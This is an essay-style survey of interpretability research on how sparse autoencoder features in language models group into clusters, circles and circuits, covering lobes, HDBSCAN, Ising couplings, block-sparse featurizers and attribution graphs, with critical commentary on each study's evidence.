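If direction and co-activation were unrelated, a map arranged by one would not show the other. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the two agree. They used a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 41. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, through the model and cut each into at most four blocks of 256 tokens. They counted a feature as firing in a block if its activation exceeded 1 on any token, a threshold that leaves out many weak activations.

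From the counts they computed all five measures in the table and ran spectral clustering on each. They call the resulting groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. The clustering used no information about direction. To see whether the lobes also occupied separate regions, they coloured the features by lobe in a two-dimensional plot of the decoder directions. With two lobes, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for chat, dialogue and other short messages and another mainly for scientific papers. All five measures found the lobe for code and mathematics.

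Li and colleagues checked the names of the lobes separately by running 10,000 documents from the Pile through the model and recording which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each block of text. The Pile labels each document with its source, and blocks from code and mathematics sources mostly activated the expected lobe. The clustering had not used these labels, so this is better evidence for the names than a reader's impression of a few features.

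They then tested the link between lobes and direction in two ways. First, they clustered the features again by cosine similarity and computed the adjusted mutual information between the two sets of clusters, which measures how much information one set gives about the other, corrected for chance agreement. Second, they trained a simple classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, and tested it on the other 20%. On both tests, phi gave the closest match between lobes and directions.

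Li and colleagues estimated what chance would give by shuffling the cosine-based cluster labels for the first test and replacing the decoder directions with random ones for the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations from the chance results, respectively. This rules out the possibility that features that fire together point in unrelated directions. They conclude that the lobes are not a statistical fluke.

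That conclusion needs some care, because the number of standard deviations depends on the number of features as well as the strength of the link. Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 features divided into two equal halves, and an algorithm put a third of the features in the wrong half. Its partition would still have a correlation of 0.33 with the true one. Chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{16384} \approx 0.008$, so this poor partition would be about 43 standard deviations from chance. A huge value shows that some link exists but gives little information about where the boundaries should be.

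The tests also don't single out one partition. The two-lobe and three-lobe versions both describe the documents sensibly, and the five measures give different boundaries on the same plot. A classifier could also predict the lobes from some simpler property of the directions, such as the difference between narrow and broad features that Gao and colleagues found, since random directions lack that property too. The lobes may also depend on the text, since features for code would rarely fire together in a collection without code.

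Li and colleagues did not explain why features that fire together have similar directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer a possible reason from a toy model. They trained a small network to compress and then rebuild lists showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one word adds correct evidence for the other. The standard account of superposition treats such overlap as harmful interference. Sharing directions this way also requires smaller weights.

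When the network had only 200 dimensions, its words formed clusters by subject and type. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in training language models. The months formed a circle, as they do in real models. If language models work the same way, clustering by direction and by co-activation gives similar results because both reflect which things occur together in the training text. The clusters would then reflect that text as much as how the model reasons.

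### The search for parallelograms

Li and colleagues also looked for finer structure, in which four features form a parallelogram. In a well-known example from earlier word models, the vector from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the vector from "king" to "queen". If features had this structure, a map could show topics and also relations, such as country to capital.

One study computed the difference between every pair of decoder directions in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary and clustered the differences with k-means. Each cluster should have represented one relation between features, but the first search found mostly noise. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, so differences can easily match by chance.

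To find out what had gone wrong, Li and colleagues switched from SAE features to the model's own early activations, and used lists of word pairs whose relations were already known. Most of the candidate shapes were still far from parallelograms, partly because word length had a large effect on the vectors. For example, "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", which distorted the shape for countries and capitals. After they used linear discriminant analysis to remove such distractions, the clusters became much tighter and the shapes much closer to parallelograms.

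However, linear discriminant analysis finds the projection that best separates already labelled groups, so tighter groups are partly guaranteed. The result suggests that irrelevant properties can hide relations in a model's activations. It doesn't show that an SAE's features form parallelograms, or that anyone could find them without knowing the relations in advance.

### Clusters of decoder directions with HDBSCAN

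Spectral clustering put every feature into a lobe, but HDBSCAN can leave features out. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal post by a group called Team Steer, applies it to the decoder directions for every layer of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, using cosine similarity and a minimum cluster size of three. The team used UMAP only afterwards, to plot the clusters in two dimensions, so the distortion in such plots did not affect the clusters.

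HDBSCAN classified more than 90% of the features as noise in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. Its best result for GPT-2 was at layer 4, where it placed about 35% of the features in clusters. HDBSCAN labels a feature as noise when it has too few close neighbours at the chosen settings, so the feature may still be clear on its own dashboard.

Some of the remaining clusters were very coherent. One at the start of GPT-2 has 17 features, all for compass directions: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. Another, at layer 5, has features for days of the week and one for "Yesterday". A third has features for different uses of the word "side", including sides of an argument, which suggests that clustering by direction can group features by a shared word even when the meanings differ.

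The compass cluster is probably a case of feature splitting, since we wouldn't expect four separate concepts of north. The team suggests that clustering can partly reverse splitting, so that a cluster in a wide dictionary stands in for a single feature of a narrower one. This would let someone map the features at several levels of detail without training several SAEs, but the team did not compare its clusters with the features of a narrower dictionary.

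A cluster of 11 features at layer 8 shows how grouping might improve labels. Some of the features' individual labels were about olive oil, baking times and sesame seeds, but others were about punctuation, numerical values and spatial relationships. A language model given the activating texts of the whole cluster described it as culinary processes and ingredients. The punctuation feature may respond specifically to punctuation in recipes, a detail missing from its own label. Or the cluster may include a few unrelated features that the summary left out. Running the features on new texts could settle this, for example by checking whether the punctuation feature activates outside recipes.

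The team chose these examples because they were interesting. The cluster numbers at layer 5 go up to at least 1,296, so that layer alone had more than a thousand clusters, and the team does not report how many made sense. The examples show that directions alone can reveal some families of features, but not how often they do. The team also tried k-means and another standard algorithm, with mixed results.

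### Clustering activations without an SAE

All of these clusters are built from features that an SAE has already learned, but a researcher can also cluster the model's activations directly. The points are then tokens in context instead of features, and each token belongs to one cluster. If this worked as well, it would be hard to justify basing a map on an SAE.

A 2026 experiment clustered activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using only k-means. It formed 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each in two until there were 2,048. Even the first 64 included recognisable groups, such as verbs, place names and drug codes. The experiment measured coherence by giving a language model 20 texts from one cluster and 20 texts from 20 different clusters, and asking it which set belonged together. The model was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% for the features of a 65,536-feature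 SAE.

The comparison was uneven. Both sets used the 20 strongest examples, but these came from about 161,000 examples for each of the 64 clusters and only 39 for a typical SAE feature. The feature's 20 were therefore about half of everything it fired on and included weaker activations, which are usually less coherent. The experiment shows that k-means finds readable groups, but not that they are more readable than SAE features.

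In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) started from k-means clusters of activations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, then fitted a model that gives each region a centre and ten directions of variation around it. They tested whether changing a few of these components could change one fact in the model, such as the continent a city is on, without disturbing others. In Gemma, the region centres alone scored 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country, compared with 72, 59 and 56 for SAE features.

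On a task that depends on the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the centres alone scored 39, SAE features scored 65, and the full method with its directions scored 80. So knowing which region a token falls in may be enough to tell what the token is about, but not to follow some of the details the model uses.

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a method that needs even fewer resources. It assigns each activation to the region of the nearest stored example if the two are close enough, and otherwise stores the activation as a new example. This needs about a thousand times less text than training a comparable SAE. Rumbelow tested it on AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts taken from the labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, the method picks the region that best separates texts with the concept from texts without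 it, then scores that region on new texts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The best version scored 0.937, compared with 0.911 for the best SAE features, picked in the same way. Of the five versions that represented a region by its average, four beat the SAE, so the lead does not depend on a single lucky setting. But a classifier that uses only which words occur scored 0.931, so the benchmark requires little beyond recognising vocabulary. The feature whose label had supplied the concept scored 0.755, which again suggests that single labels can be unreliable.

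Regions also mostly differ from SAE features. Rumbelow used the Dice measure to compare the tokens that score highest for each region with those that activate each feature most strongly. Only 11% to 20% of regions, represented by their averages, had a Dice score above 0.5 with any feature. A map of regions would therefore not duplicate a map of features, though the low overlap doesn't show that either method misses concepts the other finds.

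Rumbelow's own account of the limitations gives the best reason to keep the SAE. An activation on a colour word may carry information about the colour, the language of the sentence and the word's grammatical role. Coarse regions separate the colours, finer ones divide each colour by language, and still finer ones divide those by grammatical role. Covering every combination of ten colours, two languages and five roles would take 100 regions, none of which would represent "French" or "red" alone. A dictionary could in principle describe the same tokens with 17 features, three per token. SAEs don't always achieve this, as absorption and composition show, but only a method that splits activations into parts can show "French" as a single point on a map.

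## Finding groups of features that together represent one concept

An SAE can give "French" a single feature because a text either is in French or isn't. The day of the week, however, has seven values in a repeating order, with Monday as close to Sunday as to Tuesday. Language models often represent such concepts as curves or surfaces in activation space, with similar values close together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents weekdays as a circle, years as a helix and colours as a curved surface, with hues arranged in a ring.

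A single direction cannot describe a circle. Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, and we measure each along Monday's direction. Monday's value is 1, but Tuesday and Sunday both have a value of 0.62, so we need a second direction to tell them apart.

These shapes probably come from the training text. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which similarities between days appear in the text's statistics and then shape the model's activations. The circle of months in Prieto and colleagues' toy model is an example.

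### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues clustered SAE features to look for such shapes. To distinguish a shape that represents one concept from a combination of several, they call a set of points reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts, and separate directions for each dog breed are an example of parts that are never active together. A circle is not reducible, because each coordinate restricts the other.

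Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The first is the lowest mutual information between the two axes across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band. An irreducible concept should score high on the first and low on the second.

Engels and colleagues searched for these groups by clustering SAE features according to the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. An SAE could describe a circle with two features, but both would have to be active at most points. A large SAE can keep fewer features active by learning many of them, each for a short arc. Features for neighbouring arcs have similar decoder directions, so clustering should group them together. For each cluster, the researchers rebuilt the activations using only its features and plotted them along their main directions of variation.

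At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 features into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500. Three clusters formed clear circles: days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. In Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 features to its two nearest neighbours and dropped links with a cosine below 0.5. This gave about 2,700 clusters, again including circles for days and months. They inspected about 2,000 and found no other obvious case. They could not tell whether such concepts are rare, usually have more than two dimensions, or are missed by this kind of clustering.

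To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The researchers then took the activation on the starting day, moved its position on the circle to that of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

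For that test they fitted the circle to the prompts. The plane they found by clustering SAE features worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, it left the new answer's logit 2.01 above the old one's on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. When they applied both layer 8 circles at layer 6, the SAE version still gave a difference of 2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect. This is good evidence that clustering found something the model uses. A circle alone is not enough evidence, since GPT-2 has one for weekdays but got only 8 of the 49 questions right.

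### What the circle does

Engels and colleagues argued that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a narrower role for them in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The circle is present on the token "August". At the last token, the model combines the month with the number in layer 18, but the circle is not reliably present until around layers 22 to 25. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model generally answered "February". The model therefore seems to use the circle to represent the input and later the answer, and ordinary addition to get from one to the other. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which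 changed the input.

It is also unclear whether the points between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues noticed that the phrase "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along a curve through the days and found that the probability moved smoothly from each day to the next. Steering in a straight line made the probability jump between non-adjacent days.

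Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, attribute the smoothness to steering at layer 28, close to the output. When they steered at layer 2, the output changed in steps, staying nearly constant near each day and changing rapidly between days. Clock times moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours.

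Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days of the week behave like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. If so, a dictionary with one feature per day loses only the order of the days. Concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, may behave differently, and Gupta and colleagues leave them for future work.

### Groups that must be read together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped features by co-activation instead of direction. They used the Jaccard measure to score how often pairs of features in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B were active on the same token. They then removed weak links between features until no group had more than 200 features, which left most features on their own.

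One of the groups, at the start of GPT-2 small, has eight features: one for each day of the week and a "hub" linked to the others. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a space in front, and the hub fires alongside the feature for the day when the space is missing. A label written from the hub's strongest examples would miss this, because on its own dashboard the hub looks like a second feature for Tuesday.

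A group of features in Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. One feature responds to "some of" and another to "all of", and both fire on phrases for quantities in between. The phrase tends to be "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger and "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger. A reader would expect "most of" from the two labels together, but not from either one alone.

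These groups can be incomplete. GPT-2's group for months is missing the feature for May, which is in the dictionary but did not co-activate strongly enough with the others to join them. The features for the seven days are connected only through their hub, like the parent and child features in the previous section, so without it each would be separate.

Clarke and colleagues found that groups also become fewer and smaller as the dictionary grows, in GPT-2 dictionaries from 768 to 49,152 features wide. They suggest that a small SAE has to represent a red circle with separate features for "red" and "circle", while a large one has room for a "red circle" feature. They find the trend reassuring because most features can then be interpreted on their own. But a "red circle" feature is also an example of feature composition, so the lack of a group in a wide dictionary doesn't show that the model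 represents the concept as a single thing. Clarke and colleagues also picked their examples by searching for interpretable groups, so the examples don't show how common such groups are.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues set out the different ways in which an SAE can divide a curved concept among its features. They assume that an activation is a sum of points, each from one of a few shapes:

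$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of concepts present and $m_i$ is a point on the shape for concept $i$. An ordinary one-direction concept is the special case where the shape is a straight line. The dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the shape is $k$, so $k$ is 2 for a circle and 3 for a helix.

In **capture**, the same small set of features $S^*$, with at most $k$ members, rebuilds every point $m$ on the shape to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

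$$\Big\| m - \sum_{i \in S^*} f_i\, d_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon$$

The features stay the same, and only their strengths change from point to point. In **shattering**, each feature is active only in its own region, so moving along the shape switches one feature off and the next one on. In **dilution**, several features cover each region and the sets for different regions overlap, but no set of $k$ features can rebuild the whole shape.

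If an SAE captured the helix of years, about three features would be active for every year, and their relative strengths would identify the year. If it shattered the helix, each short run of years would have its own feature. Most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B instead had some features that followed the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. A year like 1987 would then activate one feature for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s, and only the combination would identify it.

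Capture uses fewer features but keeps more of them active at once. In a toy experiment by Engels and colleagues, an SAE with only two features used both on every point of a circle. An SAE with ten features spread them around the circle and activated only some at each point. When thousands of features are available and the number that can be active is limited, training is more likely to produce the second solution.

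There are many equally good ways to tile a shape. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason why retraining an SAE with a new seed gives different features. They also suggest that steering with one feature often works poorly because it pushes the activation off the curve.

### Couplings between features

To find the features that share a shape, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It ignores how strongly a feature fires. Each feature has a state $s_i$, which is $+1$ if the feature is active and $-1$ if it is not, and the probability of a whole pattern of states is

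$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big)$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall. A feature that is active on almost every token has a large field, but firing alongside everything else does not by itself produce strong couplings. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes the link that remains between features $i$ and $j$ once the states of all the others are known. For example, features for ovens and for salt may often fire together because both occur in recipes. Their coupling can be zero if the dictionary also has a recipe feature that accounts for this, but if no feature represents recipes, the coupling includes the indirect link.

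With only two features, the coupling has a simple formula:

$$J = \frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{n_{AB}\; n_0}{(n_A - n_{AB})(n_B - n_{AB})}$$

In the example used for the five co-activation measures in the previous section, A fires in 200 of 10,000 blocks of text and B in 100. If both fire in 80 blocks, $J$ is about 1.45. If both fire in 2, the number expected by chance, $J$ is exactly zero. If they never fire together, $J$ is minus infinity, although in practice a penalty on large couplings keeps it finite. Phi is only −0.014 in this last case, so it barely reflects that the two features exclude each other.

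The signs of the couplings show how the SAE has divided a shape. In capture, the features in a group are all active when the concept is present and all inactive otherwise, so their couplings are positive. In shattering, when one feature is active the others are off, so the couplings are negative. Dilution gives a mixture. Suppose that seven features lie around a circle and each point activates two neighbours. If the 7 neighbouring pairs have positive couplings and the other 14 pairs have negative ones, the average sign is −1/3. Bhalla and colleagues use the average sign and the size of the group to distinguish the three cases.

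Negative couplings are hard to measure for rare features. In the example, two unrelated features would have about a 13% chance of never firing together. Two unrelated features that each fire on 0.01% of tokens should fire together about once in 100 million tokens, so finding no such case in a smaller sample is very weak evidence of a negative coupling. The evidence is stronger if a third feature, such as one for dates in general, makes both likely to fire.

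Calculating the probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible pattern of active features, which is impossible for a dictionary of any useful size. Bhalla and colleagues instead choose the couplings that best predict each feature's state from the states of the others. The Louvain algorithm then groups features with strong couplings, whether positive or negative. Finally, they check that a few directions account for most of the variation within each group.

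### Tests on known shapes and on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They made 48 shapes, six versions of each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. They placed each shape at random in a 128-dimensional space and made each data point by adding together points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

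Capture was measured by how much of each shape could be rebuilt from about $k$ features picked for it. It was best with about 4 active features and got worse with fewer or more. The groups of couplings were clearest with about 8 to 16 active features, and rebuilding the data from these groups recovered all eight types of shape. The test was easier than a real model in one important way, because the shapes occurred independently of one another. Concepts in text often occur together, and a grouping method can mistake them for parts of one concept.

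The Llama experiments used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and five kinds of SAE: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features. Bhalla and colleagues wrote prompts that varied one concept at a time, such as "They are 30 years old", and repeated the capture test. The reconstruction kept improving as they added features well beyond $k$, the most a captured shape would need, and then levelled off, which suggests dilution.

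This is a problem for the Ising method. Bhalla and colleagues explain that capture and shattering produce well-defined groups of strong couplings, while dilution does not, so trained SAEs seem to be in the state where the groups are hardest to find.

The method still found some of them in a BatchTopK dictionary of 32,768 features. Without using the prompts, it found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. These four examples show that the method can work on a real dictionary, but they don't show what share of its groups are meaningful.

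Bhalla and colleagues also compared five measures of similarity between features:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | Directions | Did not separate the concepts |
| Pearson correlation | Strengths of activation | Did not separate the concepts |
| Pointwise mutual information | Co-activation relative to chance | Less clear than the best two |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one feature fires when the other does | Clear separation |
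| Ising coupling | Direct link, given all other features | Clear separation |

The comparison is very small. It covers three concepts (colours, days and temperature), with three features each that the researchers had chosen using labelled prompts, so only 9 of the 36 possible pairs of features belong to the same concept. The result gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, which did about as well and needs only simple counts. The five measures compared did not include phi, which agreed best with direction in Li and colleagues' study of lobes.

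The number of features may explain the poor result for cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues used successfully to find their circles. When seven directions are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 links them all into one group. With five directions, the similarity between neighbours is only 0.31, so none are linked. Three features picked from a larger group may not be neighbours. Real features for one concept often share a further component that raises all these values, but cosine clustering will still work best when many features cover the shape. Co-activation doesn't need many features, but it does need enough text.

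In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) independently tested grouping SAE features after training, using 128 artificial concepts, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. On average, a single feature recovered 36% of a concept's variance. Grouping the features raised this to 60% with one method and to 65% with a second, which uses partial correlations and, like the Ising model, accounts for the influence of other features. When some concepts tended to occur together, the first method's score fell to 41% and the second's to 59%. Jerpelea and Ananthram had also tried Ising-style couplings on SAEs for vision models, "without great success".

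Bhalla and colleagues call recovering shapes after training "possible but unreliable", and they regard their method as a workaround until researchers have SAEs whose basic unit is a shape. Features that belong to several shapes make the co-activation signal less clear, and any grouping method is limited by the quality of the features it starts from.

### Blocks instead of single directions

Several of the same researchers proposed such a replacement two months later. The block-sparse featurizer, from Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaces each feature with a block of a few directions:

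$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in \text{top } k} z_g D_g$$

$D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ gives the position within it. The method keeps $k$ blocks active, choosing those with the longest $z_g$. Sparsity limits the number of active blocks but not the coordinates inside them, so a single block of two directions can represent a circle without any penalty for using both. Unlike ordinary feature activations, the coordinates can also be negative, so one block can cover the whole circle.

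On artificial shapes, the three versions of Fel and colleagues' method recovered 93% to 97% of the variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. Their experiments on real networks used vision and image-generation models, where they found blocks for shadows, lighting and curves. The method has not yet been shown to work as well on language models.

Jerpelea and Ananthram got a lower score, 77%, on their own artificial data, but it did not fall when concepts occurred together. They also found that blocks have some of the old faults. Some shapes split between two blocks, and the shapes that split changed with the seed. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete during training raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. Block size is another problem. Every block had three directions, even though many concepts need only one, and some blocks combined three unrelated one-direction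 concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of different sizes, but training did not match them to the right concepts.

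## Grouping features that work together on a prompt

The clusters described so far group features that are similar across a large body of text. Explaining how a model produced one answer requires grouping the features that worked together on that prompt. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model might combine features for Dallas, Texas and capital cities. Most texts about capitals don't mention Dallas, so clustering over a whole corpus would probably put some of these features in different clusters. Conversely, two features from the same cluster may have quite different effects on a given prompt.

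### Linking features by co-activation

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for such groups in Gemma 2 2B, using a dictionary of 16,384 residual stream features for each layer. A typical prompt gives three examples, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima", and ends with "The capital city of China is". The procedure has seven steps:

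1. Run the prompt through the model and record the activation of every feature on every token.
2. In each layer, keep the features that are among the five strongest on at least one token.
3. For each pair of kept features in adjacent layers, compute the correlation between their activations across the tokens of the prompt. Link the two features if it is above 0.9.
4. Remove features with an activation density above 0.01, which fire in too many contexts, and any features left without links.
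5. Treat each connected set of the remaining features as one component.
6. Ablate each component and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change.
7. Steer the model by ablating a component that matches the prompt and amplifying one that doesn't.

For most prompts, only two or three components had a large effect. When prompted for the capital of China, the model originally answered "Beijing" with a probability of 97%. Ablating one component made "Madrid" the top answer, at 39%, followed by other capitals. Ablating another made the model more likely to name China itself. Deng and colleagues therefore interpreted the first component as representing the concept (China) and the second as representing the relation (capital city).

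They then tested steering on questions with new wording and no examples. When they ablated the China component and amplified the Nigeria component, the model answered a question about China's language with "English", Nigeria's official language. They also changed the relation alone, and the concept and relation together. The table shows how often the model gave the intended new answer.

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
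|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency and language of 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words into three languages | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Five transformations of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for country facts were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%. For verbs, changing only the relation never worked when the new relation was synonym, antonym or past tense, so the 23% average comes entirely from capitalising the verb and giving its first letter.

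These rates describe the best components, not typical ones. Deng and colleagues chose the components by hand, partly by checking whether ablating them changed the answer in a sensible way, and they tuned the steering strength. For translation and verbs, where single components did not work well enough, they combined several. On country facts, steering with only the most influential feature for each concept and relation succeeded 83%, 83% and 75% of the time, so the rest of the group helped, but one feature was enough in most cases.

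The components would have been hard to find from feature labels. No component from prompts about Spain had a feature whose Neuronpedia label mentioned Spain. Some components for the word "beautiful" included features with labels about Scotland, and some for translation languages included features with labels about programming. Deng and colleagues take these mismatches as a sign that SAE features are partly polysemantic. Poor labels could also explain them, since GPT-4o mini wrote the labels.

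### What a correlation on one prompt can show

The link rule has a weakness that Deng and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose two features fire only on the word "China", with activations $a$ and $b$. In a prompt of $T$ tokens, subtracting the average from the first feature's activations leaves $a(1 - 1/T)$ on "China" and $-a/T$ everywhere else. The second feature gives the same pattern with $b$ in place of $a$, so the two are proportional and their correlation is exactly 1. A feature for the country and a feature for words starting with "Ch" would be perfectly correlated, even if only one of them affected the answer.

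The examples in the prompt reduce this problem. A feature for countries in general would fire on Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia as well as China. If it fired once for each country in a prompt of 32 tokens, its correlation with a China-only feature would be about 0.48, which is too low to link them. But the examples cannot separate two properties if "China" is the only word in the prompt that has either one. The rule can also miss features that work together but fire on different tokens. A feature that fires on each "capital" and another that fires on each "city" would have a correlation of −0.14.

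The rule may therefore sort features mainly by the token on which they fire. Sorting by token alone would often separate a concept from a relation, because the prompt expresses them with different words. For each country, Deng and colleagues kept only the features that its components shared across questions about its capital, currency and language. This removes features specific to one question, but a feature for the spelling of "China" would remain.

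When Deng and colleagues steered from other verbs towards "sink" in the past tense, the model answered "sought" and "slid" instead of "sank". They suggest that the "sink" component may represent words beginning with "s". Ablating verb components also lowered accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%, so those components included features with other uses.

### From correlation to contribution

Correlation also cannot show which feature influences which. For that, researchers build circuits, which are graphs of how features contribute to one another and to the output. Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), for tasks such as subject-verb agreement. Measuring each feature's effect exactly requires a separate run of the model for every active feature, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues explain in *circuit-tracer* (2025). Marks and colleagues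 instead used a faster but less accurate estimate based on gradients. Their method also needed a set of prompts and a measure of performance for each task.

MLP layers made these circuits hard to calculate. An SAE feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so its effect on a feature after the next MLP has no simple formula. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda avoided this problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) by using transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input and can therefore replace the MLP.

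Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model". To study one prompt, they fix its attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values from the real model. The path from one feature to the next is then linear, so the input to feature $t$ is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

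$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of node $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. In the simplest case, with one decoder direction and no attention between the nodes, $w_{s \to t}$ is the dot product of $s$'s decoder direction and $t$'s encoder weights. Each term of the sum is an edge in what Ameisen and colleagues call an attribution graph. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, the edge between them has a value of 2.

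Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the likely output tokens, and the transcoder's errors. An error node adds back the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce, so that the graph matches the real model's output exactly on that prompt. Without error nodes and fixed attention, the best replacement for an 18-layer model matched that model's top predicted token on only about half of the test prompts.

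Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another through paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning a graph keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the graph's completeness by about 20%. Completeness measures how much of the influence comes from features rather than errors. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

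### Supernodes

To make a graph readable, researchers combine nodes with similar roles into "supernodes". In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model has to complete the acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features fire on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts of the word. For this prompt, only the word's first letter, D, matters, and all three features contribute to the same later features, so they form one supernode. In a sentence about digital cameras, the differences between them might matter more.

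A supernode can include a feature that usually responds to something else. In a prompt about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues grouped several features for his name with one that fires more strongly on the word "synergy". They tried to automate the grouping by clustering the decoder vectors or the connections in the graph, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their supernodes were, and left readers to judge.

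### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state first or just memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

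The graph had supernodes for "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital". It also had supernodes for output features that promote particular words, labelled "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Dallas" supernode promoted "Texas", which promoted "say Austin". The "capital" supernode promoted "say a capital", which also promoted "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses two steps, alongside a shortcut.

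To test this, they inhibited each group in the real model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but barely affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to give answers that weren't capitals.

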